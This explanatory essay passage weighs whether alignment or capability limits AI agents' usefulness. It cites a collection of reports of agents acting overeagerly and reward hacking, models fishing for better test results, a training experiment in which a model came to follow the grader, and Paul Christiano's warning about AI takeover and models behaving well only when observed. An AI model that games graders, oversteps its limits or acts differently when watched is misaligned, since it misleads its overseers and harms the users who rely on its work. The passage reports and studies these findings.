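Poor alignment reduces the value of an agent's work partly by making people check it more carefully. Under OpenAI's formula for GDPval, an expert whose model does good enough work 60 percent of the time needs about 275 minutes for a task that would take 404 minutes alone, including 109 minutes to check the model's work. If the expert distrusts the model and checks for twice as long, the total rises to about 384 minutes, which saves only about 20 minutes. The model's ability also makes a large difference, since the total falls to about 194 minutes if its work is good enough 80 percent of the time and checking still takes 109 minutes.

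*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier classified 43 percent of them as overeagerness and only 6 percent as reward hacking. It rated the harm as significant or severe in about a fifth of cases. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how many tasks went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Some of the agents classified as overeager may have misunderstood what their users wanted.

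More capable models are more useful but still not fully trustworthy. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Fable 5 is also the model that fished for better results in Epoch AI's test, but its users in METR's study could easily check its work by timing the program.

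The models that cheat least still fall short of what employers want. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees. If cheating were the main obstacle to usefulness, a model that cheats in less than 1 percent of Gray Swan's runs should have come closer to meeting that standard.

### Three positions and their predictions

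Important abilities are still missing. Ben Goertzel says Astra lacks a creative spark. François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation says a gap remains between AI and people in learning new skills, even after AI's near-perfect scores on its games. Epoch AI considers learning an unfamiliar game a reasonable stand-in for learning on the job, an ability that would make a system much more capable than current ones.

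This position predicts that even honest, obedient models will keep failing at some things that people can do. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit the prediction well, and so do the gaps in vision and physical skill, such as a robot's inability to insert a key, which better aims would not fix. Alignment is therefore not yet the main obstacle to human-level breadth, but it may become so, because several gaps that critics pointed to in 2025 have since closed.

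**Alignment and ability can't be separated.** On this view, working out what someone wants is itself a cognitive ability. People seldom spell out everything they care about, so an agent asked to clear a shared storage area has to realize that it shouldn't delete other teams' files. OpenAI says Astra is its most aligned model partly because it better understands users' intentions.

To do what people want reliably, a model has to understand what they want and also act on that understanding. If understanding were enough, models would become better aligned as they became more capable. The change from Sol to Astra is consistent with that, since Astra was better at both. But in the o3 experiment, further training for capability made the model follow the grader more closely, and some models recognized a rule and still broke it.

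**Alignment is the main problem.** Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk that AI will take over within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

Christiano's warning about safety doesn't require AI to match people at everything, since a system could do great harm without being able to follow a film or fold laundry. Pointing to abilities that AI lacks is therefore a weak reply to him, unless they are abilities a takeover would require, such as carrying out plans over months.

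If his worry is right, then as models improve, they will behave well where a grader can see them and less well elsewhere. The o3 experiment and Fable 5.2's response to the line about testing both fit this prediction. But the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than many of their competitors, and Astra stayed within its limits in OpenAI's test even when it could not complete the task without exceeding them. A model that shared its developers' aims would produce these results, but so would one that had become better at recognizing tests.

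Falling cheating rates also don't guarantee less harm. The UK institute warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that are more harmful and harder to detect. Wider use can also increase harm. If a model cheats on 4 percent of a million tasks a day, and its successor cheats on 0.8 percent of 10 million, the number of tasks involving cheating doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 a day.
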